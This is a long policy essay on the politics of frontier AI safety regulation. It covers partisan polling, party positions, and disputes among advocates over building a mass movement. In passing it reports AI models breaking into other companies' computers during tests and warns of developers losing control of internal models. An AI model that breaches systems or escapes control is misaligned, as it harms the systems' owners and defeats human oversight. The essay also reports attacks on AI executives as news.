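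The nuclear engineers also had an easier problem. They could name the accident they feared, build a small version of it and measure when a metal tube would break. Nobody has a comparable equation to predict when an AI model would escape control. The engineers still overlooked the stuck valve and the confused operators, which is a reason for AI laws to require reports of small failures as well as tests for expected ones.

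The protesters' methods apply less well to AI. A reactor took years to build and could not be moved, so opponents had time to find the site, occupy it and go to court. Under the local data center limits passed in November, a developer could still train a large model in less than six months, or train it somewhere else. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it to another country in hours. Delay hurt utilities partly because their need for the electricity fell each year. Delay costs AI companies money because they badly want the computing power, so they have reason to move a project that a utility would have canceled.

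The largest difference is in the campaigners' goals. Many opponents of nuclear power wanted no reactors at all, so a ban that could be lifted only on a condition nobody could meet served them very well. Such a ban would also suit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants frontier development shut down. Advocates who want companies to release models after testing them would need a condition that names a body to decide whether it has been met and sets a deadline for that decision.

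## Whether a wider conflict turns into a conflict between parties

A federal safety law for frontier AI could last or be repeatedly reversed, depending on whether the two parties end up on opposite sides. California's ban on new nuclear reactors outlasted three Republican governors. American climate policy has been much less stable. Barack Obama took the country into the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump took it out, Joe Biden took it back in, and Trump took it out again.

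### How an issue becomes partisan

A conflict starts to divide the parties when the issue begins to win votes. One party's leaders take a clear position, and the other party's leaders may then take the opposite one because their donors want it or because they don't want to give their rivals a victory. Voters without a firm opinion follow the leaders they already trust. After that, a politician who breaks with the party risks losing a primary, and a bill's chances depend mainly on which party governs.

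Experiments support the claim that voters follow leaders. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge a welfare plan and told them which party in Congress supported it. Liberal students backed a harsh plan if Democrats supported it, and conservative students backed a generous one if Republicans did. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz found a similar pattern in real elections, where voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's views.

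Climate change began as a concern in both parties and became a conflict between them. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect. In the late 1990s Gallup found that about half of each party believed the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats believed this, but only about four in ten Republicans did. In a Pew survey from March 2022, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat.

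Democratic as well as Republican leaders contributed to Republican voters' skepticism about climate change. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) found that news coverage of the issue contained more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republican voters grew more skeptical after hearing from the Democrats. If the same happens with AI, a prominent Democrat who campaigns for model testing could reduce Republican support for it.

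### Whether the gap over AI has grown

In 2023, 59% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 46% of Democrats. By June 2025, the two parties were equally concerned (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). But a gap has opened between liberals and conservatives in concern that AI will end humanity. YouGov found them about equally concerned in 2023, and by 2026 liberals were 17 points more concerned.

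Opinion on regulation and data centers has moved differently. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys taken about four months apart that year, with mostly the same respondents. People in both parties became more critical of the industry between the two surveys.

| Question | Earlier survey | Later survey | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023: Democrats 46%, Republicans 59% | June 2025: Democrats 51%, Republicans 50% | −13, then +1 |
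| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023: liberals 42%, conservatives 45% | 2026: liberals 61%, conservatives 44% | −3, then +17 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026: Democrats 77%, Republicans 53% | June–July 2026: Democrats 80%, Republicans 58% | +24, then +22 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | February–March 2026: Democrats 57%, Republicans 39% | June–July 2026: Democrats 69%, Republicans 54% | +18, then +15 |

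About 510 Republicans answered each Annenberg survey, so the margin of error for a change between the two is roughly 8 points. The 15-point rise in Republican opposition to data centers is therefore real, but the slight narrowing of both gaps could be chance. The surveys were also only four months apart, and both came before the autumn campaign.

In Annenberg's summer survey, only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans thought the government had done too much to regulate AI. The parties differed mainly in how many thought it had done about the right amount, which was 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats. Far more people worried about excessive regulation in 2023. Governing (2023) cites a Pew survey in which 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats thought regulation would go too far, though that question was about the future.

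The size of the gap between the parties depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted guardrails, a gap of only 5 points (Cawley, 2026, *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*). A July survey found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*). But in September, YouGov reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

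The Associated Press–NORC poll from late September falls near the upper end of this range, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thinking AI was developing too fast. Labow also found that similar shares of each party gave high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. The parties disagreed more about the environment, which mattered more to Democrats, and about the economy and competition with China, which mattered more to Republicans.

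China is probably the easiest of these subjects for Republican leaders to use against safety rules. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarized a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split over whether to accept falling behind to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

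Part of the gap may also reflect who is in power. Republicans were more worried than Democrats under Biden, and Democrats became more worried under Trump. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, who trusted the European Union more. If the party in power explains much of the gap, the gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president. Distrust of the party in power also creates a difficulty for the December bills, because Trump's appointees, whom most Democratic voters distrust, would run the new regulator at first.

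AI in late 2026 is therefore much less partisan than climate change, and the parties differ by at most about 24 points on these questions. More than half of Republicans think AI is moving too fast and that the government has done too little, while fewer than a quarter call climate change a major threat.

### Republicans

Trump's statements have been inconsistent. On September 13 he warned against slowing AI down but was not against some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). The next day he said the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world was a hoax, and compared it to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, 2026, *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings*). He also posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

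Trump signed the voluntary safety accord two weeks later. In early November, days after his party's defeat, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treated this as a change of tone. But Bloomberg reported that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" to manage carefully and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation."

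These statements are consistent if Trump accepts voluntary measures and his own power to intervene but rejects binding rules. Safety advocates would still lose if he held that position, but it would send Republican voters a weaker signal than if he called the danger a hoax every week. The Associated Press–NORC interviews began ten days after the "hoax" posts, and most Republicans still said AI was moving too fast. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we can't tell whether the posts persuaded anyone.

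Other Republicans disagree with Trump and with each other. The technology investors who want preemption are well connected. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group, include executives at David Sacks's venture capital firm and a consultant who apparently oversees Vice President JD Vance's relationships with donors. If Vance runs for president in 2028, those donors could influence the party's position after Trump.

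Conservative populists see the same investors as the problem. On September 9, Joe Allen, a writer associated with Steve Bannon's *War Room* program, appeared at a Dallas policy event with Joe Lonsdale, a backer of Leading the Future. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports that Allen called AI agents "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies. He was describing loss of control, the danger that most worries safety advocates, in terms a hard-right audience already used about the border.

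Republican state officials have a further reason to resist Washington, because preemption would take away their own powers. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) named Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida as one of the loudest supporters of state regulation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is a Republican and DeSantis's former chief of staff. The state has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, which goes further than anything most Democratic states have tried. But Florida's position could change with its officeholders, since Leading the Future backed Byron Donalds, who ran to succeed DeSantis.

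### Democrats

Democratic leaders have moved toward the issue quickly. Mills and Curi describe a study in which the research firm Upswing examined nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases from 21 possible presidential candidates, covering January 1 to October 15, 2026. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the releases, where technology became the second most common subject after jobs and the economy. Reset Tech, a nonprofit that favors technology regulation, commissioned the study. The releases concentrated on data centers and on banning phones in schools, so a candidate can talk much more about technology without mentioning the testing of AI models.

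Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to split into more than two camps now that they have won. Progressives, led by Bernie Sanders, want moratoriums and protection for workers, including a tax program that Representatives Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs proposed in August. Business-friendly Democrats tend to prefer milder measures, such as agreements that require a data center's owner to benefit the surrounding community.

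Other Democrats would start with measures most people already accept, such as writing California's and New York's disclosure rules into federal law or limiting addictive features aimed at children. This program is probably the easiest to pass, but it would change little about how the largest developers build models, because they already have to follow those state rules.

The camp closest to safety advocates wants independent audits of frontier models and limits on exports of advanced chips to adversaries. The export limits also appeal to Republicans who worry about China, such as Pete Ricketts. A party that defined itself by opposition to AI companies might give audits less attention than a moratorium, which is simpler to explain and sounds tougher.

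Many of the new members have never worked on AI, which gives every camp a chance to recruit them. One party insider told Irwin: "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark."

Voters do not clearly favor either party on AI. In an NBC News poll in March, reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), 20% thought Republicans were better on the issue and 19% thought Democrats were. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage, while Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican edge in a New York Times/Siena poll. Labow reported 23% for Democrats, 21% for Republicans and 39% for neither. Ortutay and Sanders noted that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI.

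### Supporting both parties or choosing one

Public First supports candidates in both parties because, according to Gage, it thinks both must treat the issue as their own. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together want to make Democrats the party that stands up to AI-industry money.

Safety advocates have reason to work with both parties, because Trump keeps his veto until January 2029 and a federal safety law before then needs Republican help. Advocates who expect dangerous models within that time can't wait for a Democratic president. A law that both parties supported would also be more likely to survive the next change of government. The 2022 climate law, which passed without a Republican vote, lost many of its tax credits in 2025, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House.

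But a weakness of Public First's approach is that broad agreement among voters often produces no law. In 2013 around nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill written by a Democratic and a Republican senator got only 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it. Neither party loses much by neglecting a bill that both mildly favor.

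Political scientists say a party owns an issue when voters trust it more to handle that issue, as they have usually trusted Democrats on health care and Republicans on crime. A party that owns an issue has more reason to act on it. In *Partisan Priorities* (2013), Patrick Egan found that parties earn this reputation by making an issue a priority, with money and legislation. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without any Republican votes, after decades of promising to expand health insurance, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017.

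One party's ownership of the issue could also push the other to respond. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, and independents sided with Democrats on the issue. A Republican in a competitive district may therefore support a safety bill to avoid losing to an opponent who already does. Trump's softer tone after the midterms is consistent with this, though he had said much the same before the "hoax" posts.

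A simple comparison shows what the one-party strategy has to achieve. Democrats have held the presidency and both chambers in three of the 17 Congresses since 1993. If owning the issue gave them a 50% chance of passing a safety law each time they held all three, the average chance per Congress would be:

(3 / 17) × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9%

The two-party strategy is better if it offers more than a 9% chance in a typical Congress, which is a low bar. The 50% figure may also be too high for the one-party strategy, because full control is not enough to pass most laws. The climate law avoided the Senate's 60-vote requirement because it consisted largely of taxes and spending. A duty to test models normally could not avoid it, and Democrats last had 60 senators in early 2010. To pass one, they would have to change the Senate's rules or win Republican votes after years of campaigning against the party.

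The one-party strategy is more likely to work in the states. California, New York and Illinois, which passed frontier safety bills, all have Democratic governors and legislatures. If AI safety became a Democratic issue, that could lead to more laws like California's but make it harder for Republicans such as Utah's Doug Fiefia, who already faced White House pressure, to propose them.

It would also give Democrats more control over what the laws contain. Egan found that parties pay less attention to public opinion on the issues they own and tend to follow their most committed supporters. In AI policy, those supporters may care more about data centers and jobs than about audits. Safety advocates who choose this strategy would still have to persuade the party.

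The midterms made the two-party strategy harder too, because four of Public First's five Republican candidates lost. Public First will need to work with Republicans it did not help elect, including some who took industry money. Leading the Future supported Nathaniel Moran, for example, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. His could be one of the Republican votes that a safety law needs, but a campaign against industry money would have reason to attack him.

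## The dispute among safety advocates over building a mass movement

Safety advocates disagree about whether to organize the public themselves. Unlike a super PAC, which needs donors and a few professionals, a mass movement needs members who will march, call legislators and vote together. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, advised against trying. He thought a movement would put AI safety's two political assets, sincere public support and respected experts, at risk.

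He was reacting to early attempts to build a mass movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt frontier development, had just made national headlines in Britain with a campaign against Google DeepMind.

### Whether a funded movement looks artificial

Leicht argues that legislators treat organized supporters as a sample of a larger public. If 5,000 people organize against AI on their own, a legislator can guess that many more agree. If a foundation paid to recruit the 5,000, there may be hardly anyone else who agrees. Once the funding becomes known, legislators may also discount people who would have called their offices anyway.

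Leicht thinks the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws failed partly because senators believed the opposition to it was genuine. PauseAI had joined the opposition, but Leicht considered its part too small, compared with Steve Bannon's, for the moratorium's supporters to exploit.

Since then, opponents have made the accusation without waiting for a movement to form. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread of September 8, 2026 had 173 million views within weeks. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts attacking people who warn about AI and sorted them into nine lines of attack, all of which spiked right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or its political groups, including Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz, though others had no known connection. Johnston found the posts by searching for the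 attacks, so his results show who was pushing the accusation but not how many people sincerely believed it.

Wang's (2026) Stanford Review investigation, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, described a premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* described Humans First, an advocacy group that recruits on both the left and the right, as a front for effective altruists.

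Staying out of mass politics does not protect advocates from the charge. Coxon was one employee posting on social media, and the critics attacked researchers' donors and friends instead. The public seems to have paid more attention to the warning than to the attacks, since polling cited by Johnston suggested AI's salience rose more in a week than in the previous year.

Leicht was more worried about officials, and the attacks worked better on them. The White House shared a post that said America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism," and Trump called the danger a hoax around the same time. But he signed the voluntary accord two weeks later, so officials can apparently dismiss the advocates and still respond to the concern.

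The protest groups are also much poorer than the charge implies. PauseAI expected its money to run out in October 2026. The super PAC networks are the rich organizations, and much of their money comes from people at AI companies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, also criticizes them, but for being too close to the industry, and wants people outside that circle to lead. A campaign funded by lab employees can look artificial to both the industry's supporters and its opponents.

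### Whether other causes would take it over

Few people will join a movement because of a technical argument about extinction. Leicht expects most members to join because they worry about jobs or the environment or dislike large corporations, and he doubts that the leaders could keep them focused on extinction risk. A road safety campaign can move from seat belts to speed limits and check each time whether deaths fell. Members of an AI safety movement can't observe whether the risk of extinction fell, so they can't tell whether a new demand helped, and causes with visible results gradually take over.

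Some likely allies do want to shift the focus from AI safety to corporate power. Schneier, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, urges organizers to resist corporate power and dismisses "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence." The technology critic Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, does not believe that AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks the idea may help a movement against big tech. An ally like Merchant can welcome the fear of extinction without caring much about the testing laws it is supposed to produce.

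PauseAI's American branch tries to prevent this by choosing members based on the demand they support. Its organizing director, Felix De Simone, told Transformer for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that people could join for any reason as long as they agreed with the group's proposed solutions.

A precise demand can also attract people. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (July 2026), the novelist Robin Sloan described joining a San Francisco march because it demanded only that the head of every major laboratory publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly did the same. Sloan would have skipped a march against AI in general. But a small group is easy to keep on message, and a similar protest in March had drawn between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer.

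The clearest example of drift so far involved professionals. *The Flood*, Leicht's essay from the summer of 2026, describes ads that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran against Lori Trahan after she and Jay Obernolte released their draft federal law. The draft would have written the most ambitious state safety laws into federal law in exchange for preemption. According to Leicht, the ads ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings.

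He attributes this to the very broad alliance the group had joined to defeat the moratorium. Child-safety groups and labor unions will fight preemption, and most would never accept it in exchange for rules on frontier models, because they did not join to get those rules. The alliance could therefore block a bill but could not negotiate a compromise.

The group was also betting that waiting would bring a better offer. Trahan's December bill was a better offer, though the midterms probably did more than the ads to produce it. Leicht's preferred course would have meant accepting a weaker offer in June.

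### Whether it would demand the wrong policies

Researchers keep revising their views on which rules would reduce the danger. Leicht points out that a movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or on a threshold of 10^25 operations, would by 2025 have been defending a demand that no longer made sense. An expert group can drop such a demand quickly, but a movement's members may see the change as a betrayal and may split over it. The rules that experts do agree on, such as transparency and protection for whistleblowers, are too modest to draw large crowds to protests.

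He compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one demand but could not unite them behind another. Much of that coalition later regrouped behind Nigel Farage's Reform UK, mainly over immigration, so the example helps his case less than it seems to. Movements can change their demands, though they tend to change them toward whatever angers their members most.

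In an interview with ChinaTalk before the midterms, Leicht gave a more specific reason to expect bad policy. People who fear for their jobs want companies to stop deploying AI agents in workplaces, but they have no particular objection to a laboratory building a better model and using it only internally. Safety advocates worry most about those internal models, because someone could steal one or its developer could lose control of it. A coalition of both groups could win a "pause" that removes AI agents from workplaces while the laboratories use the freed computing power to build their next model.

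Advocates of a pause reply that Leicht's program has a gap. He favors transparency first, then outside audits, then narrow interventions as needed. They argue that if an auditor finds in 2028 that a model is too dangerous to continue with, somebody will need the authority and public support to stop it, and that it would be late to start seeking either then.

The policy record so far is mixed. Bernie Sanders's moratorium tied data centers to a long list of unrelated laws, much as Leicht would have predicted. But the three December bills, which followed the loudest months of public debate on the issue yet, deal directly with dangerous models. Leicht had also told ChinaTalk that AI safety was unlikely to become a major political issue, because a loss of control serious enough to alarm people would probably be a catastrophe. However, the break-ins that companies disclosed in September alarmed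 people without being catastrophes.

### The case for mobilizing the public

Supporters of a mass movement point first to how fragile the experts' gains were. Transformer reported that Biden's executive order was gone and that, by late 2025, the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act, which contained testing and transparency rules that safety advocates had championed. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that safety advocates would never match the industry's power unless they allied with groups that have power of their own.

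Most Americans already want AI to slow down, so supporters of a mass movement want to give them something to do about it. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs GuardRail Now, thinks advocates should go straight to parents worried about chatbots and residents worried about data centers, then talk to them about extinction. He wants ordinary people to explain AI to their neighbors. Akshyae Singh's eight-week Frame Fellowship trains people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

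Building a mass movement means giving up some control over its message. A nurse who speaks at a town meeting won't use an alignment researcher's wording, and may think chatbots in schools are more urgent than superintelligence. McCoy accepts that because he expects Congress to pass some AI legislation in any case, and thinks whoever has organized by then will shape it.

Zohran Mamdani's former campaign manager, who now advises Guardrails Alliance, makes a more confrontational case for a mass movement in the LessWrong post *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026). The former manager argues that any rule that meaningfully reduces the risk of extinction, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also reduce the profits of the companies it covers. The post's author therefore expects those companies, including Anthropic, which now has public shareholders, to oppose such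 a rule once it has a real chance of passing. On this view, only people used to fighting corporations, such as unions and the populist left, can beat that opposition, and the fight would last decades because the technology will keep changing after the first law passes.

The first step is nearly right. A company that pauses alone loses customers to competitors, but a rule that stops every company costs each one less and may even save them money they would have spent racing. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories endorsed some way of pacing development, and by late September Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had too, according to Johnston. They might support a rule that binds everyone and still fight hard over who enforces it. Treating every laboratory as an enemy would lose advocates that support and most of the money that has paid for pro-safety campaigns.

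A month before the midterms, the progressive group Guardrails Action warned candidates in a letter to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). An organization can send such a letter without having many members, and the movement that would carry out the threat is still small. PauseAI has run a campaign across 12 national groups and held what it called the largest AI safety protest to date, but that protest drew 300 people in London, far fewer than the Polish campaign against ACTA.

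PauseAI argues that an organization has to exist before an opportunity arrives, because nobody can recruit and train members in the few weeks when the public is paying attention. September 2026 was such an opportunity, but PauseAI expected to run out of money about a month later. The shortage could mean that donors had neglected a good idea or that anxious people don't often join organizations, and the attendance figures are consistent with both explanations.

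### Choosing allies, demands and timing

Selective widening is a third option, between a mass movement and quiet expert work. Advocates choose which groups to bring in, when, and on which demand, and have the legislative text ready beforehand. Leicht favors a version of this approach and admires Encode, a youth advocacy group, for working on laws against sexual images of children, an issue on which it could credibly speak for young people. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes a related case for keeping safety separate from other issues and giving people on each side of politics their own reason to care.

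Suppose advocates want companies to report when a model breaks into someone else's computers. Banks and hospitals would want that warning even if they had never thought about extinction, because models might break into their systems. Banks have already shown that they can get officials to listen. Leicht told ChinaTalk that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved in AI policy after banks alarmed about cyberattacks contacted his department.

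The advocates would draft a short bill with their lawyers. It would give a developer 72 hours to tell the owner of the breached system and a federal regulator. The duty would cover tests and models that a company uses only internally, because the AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing and the September break-ins happened during tests. The bill would leave out data centers and preemption because banks and hospitals may disagree with the advocates' other allies about them. A friendly committee chair would hold the text until the next serious breach, then schedule a hearing within days.

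The earlier model of influence illustrates the possible gain, with the advocates again starting with 20 units against 80. In a broad campaign, newcomers bring 200 units, 60% of which go to the advocates. In the selective campaign, banks and hospitals bring only 60 units, but 90% go to the advocates.

Broad: (20 + 0.6 × 200) / 300 = 47%

Selective: (20 + 0.9 × 60) / 160 = 46%

Neither campaign reaches a majority, but the selective one gets almost the same share with less than a third of the new influence. If the companies respond by adding 50 units, the advocates' share drops to 40% in the broad campaign and 35% in the selective one. The selective campaign therefore does better only if it provokes a much smaller response. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that a few large safety groups are an easy target for opponents' spending, and that many separate groups with different politics would attract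 less of it.

The method has other weaknesses. Banks might accept private warnings for themselves and lose interest in a law. A reporting law also wouldn't stop a company from building anything. In a conversation with Qureshi, Encode's founder acknowledged that the California and New York laws have a similar limit, since many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. The founder still valued those laws because they give governments practice at regulating AI. The founder's approach to uncertain situations was to try everything, so even Encode, which Leicht holds up as a model, is less selective than his argument suggests.

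### Threats, violence and moderate allies

In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

A more serious attack came on April 10, 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence." Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people for shooting at the house and released them during the investigation.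 They reportedly had no connection to the first man.

Many strangers on social media cheered. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* connects the cheering to young people who blame AI for their poor job prospects, and predicts that more of them will see AI executives as justified targets.

People disagree about whether organizing a mass movement makes violence more or less likely. If large numbers of people are told that a few companies may kill everyone, some of those people will be unstable. If one listener in a million turned violent, an audience of 300 would almost certainly include no one who did, while an audience of 50 million would include about 50. Transformer suggests that political work gives angry people a better outlet, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might have expected. One arson attack can't settle the question.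 Both views could be right, in which case the danger arises when a huge audience hears the warning but has very few organizations to join.

Careless language is easier to control. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

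Researchers call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how it affects support for moderates in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). In two online experiments with about 2,800 people, they described animal rights or climate groups that used either moderate or radical methods. When one group used radical methods, people supported the moderate group more, apparently because the moderates seemed reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical methods did not have this effect.

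In 2024, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain. Its roadblocks were unpopular and the group thought it had failed, but more moderate groups then made progress on home insulation.

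These real cases involved blocked roads. The historical evidence on violence is less favorable. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow compared American counties near civil rights protests in the 1960s and found that nonviolent protests increased the Democratic vote, while violent ones moved white voters toward the Republicans.

Leicht adds that moderates benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals. In AI safety, moderates and radicals often share donors and conferences, and most voters have never heard of any of the groups. A hunger strike like Michaël Trazzi's week-long protest outside Google DeepMind's London offices might still make a testing law look moderate. A firebombing is more likely to leave the law's supporters denying any connection to the attacker.

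### How much time there is

Much of this dispute stems from differing views about when dangerous systems will arrive. In a hypothetical example, a precise testing law would take four years to pass, has a 50% chance of passing and would remove 60% of the risk, for an average reduction of 30%. A blunt limit on computing would take one year, has a 30% chance of passing and would remove 20% of the risk, for an average reduction of 6%.

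Someone who expects dangerous systems within three years can only turn to the blunt limit, because the precise law would arrive too late. The limit's defects hardly matter in that case. Someone who expects such systems in 20 years would much prefer the precise law, and would oppose the blunt limit if fighting for it cut the precise law's chance from 50% to below 40%, because the loss would exceed the 6 points the limit offers.

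People who want a pause mostly reason from short timelines. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, for example, starts from the belief that superintelligence is "extremely near." Leicht's worry about outdated demands matters more over decades, as the long life of some nuclear bans suggests. But his point about models that companies use only internally should trouble people with short timelines most, because a pause on deployment could use up their only chance. The argument about corporate power depends less on timing, since its author expects the fight to take decades anyway.

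People who expect danger soon also have reason to doubt that a movement can form fast enough. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing public support. But that campaign took 20 years to end the slave trade and about 30 more to abolish slavery. PauseAI believes it could organize a focused constituency in time under a wide range of forecasts.

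Someone with only three years to act might do better to work through people who already have an audience than to build a new one. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) recommends recruiting partisan figures with large followings, because Trump may be the only person who could bring about a pause on his own. Even then, garrison expects it to be extremely hard to get Trump to do something he thinks would hurt the stock market.
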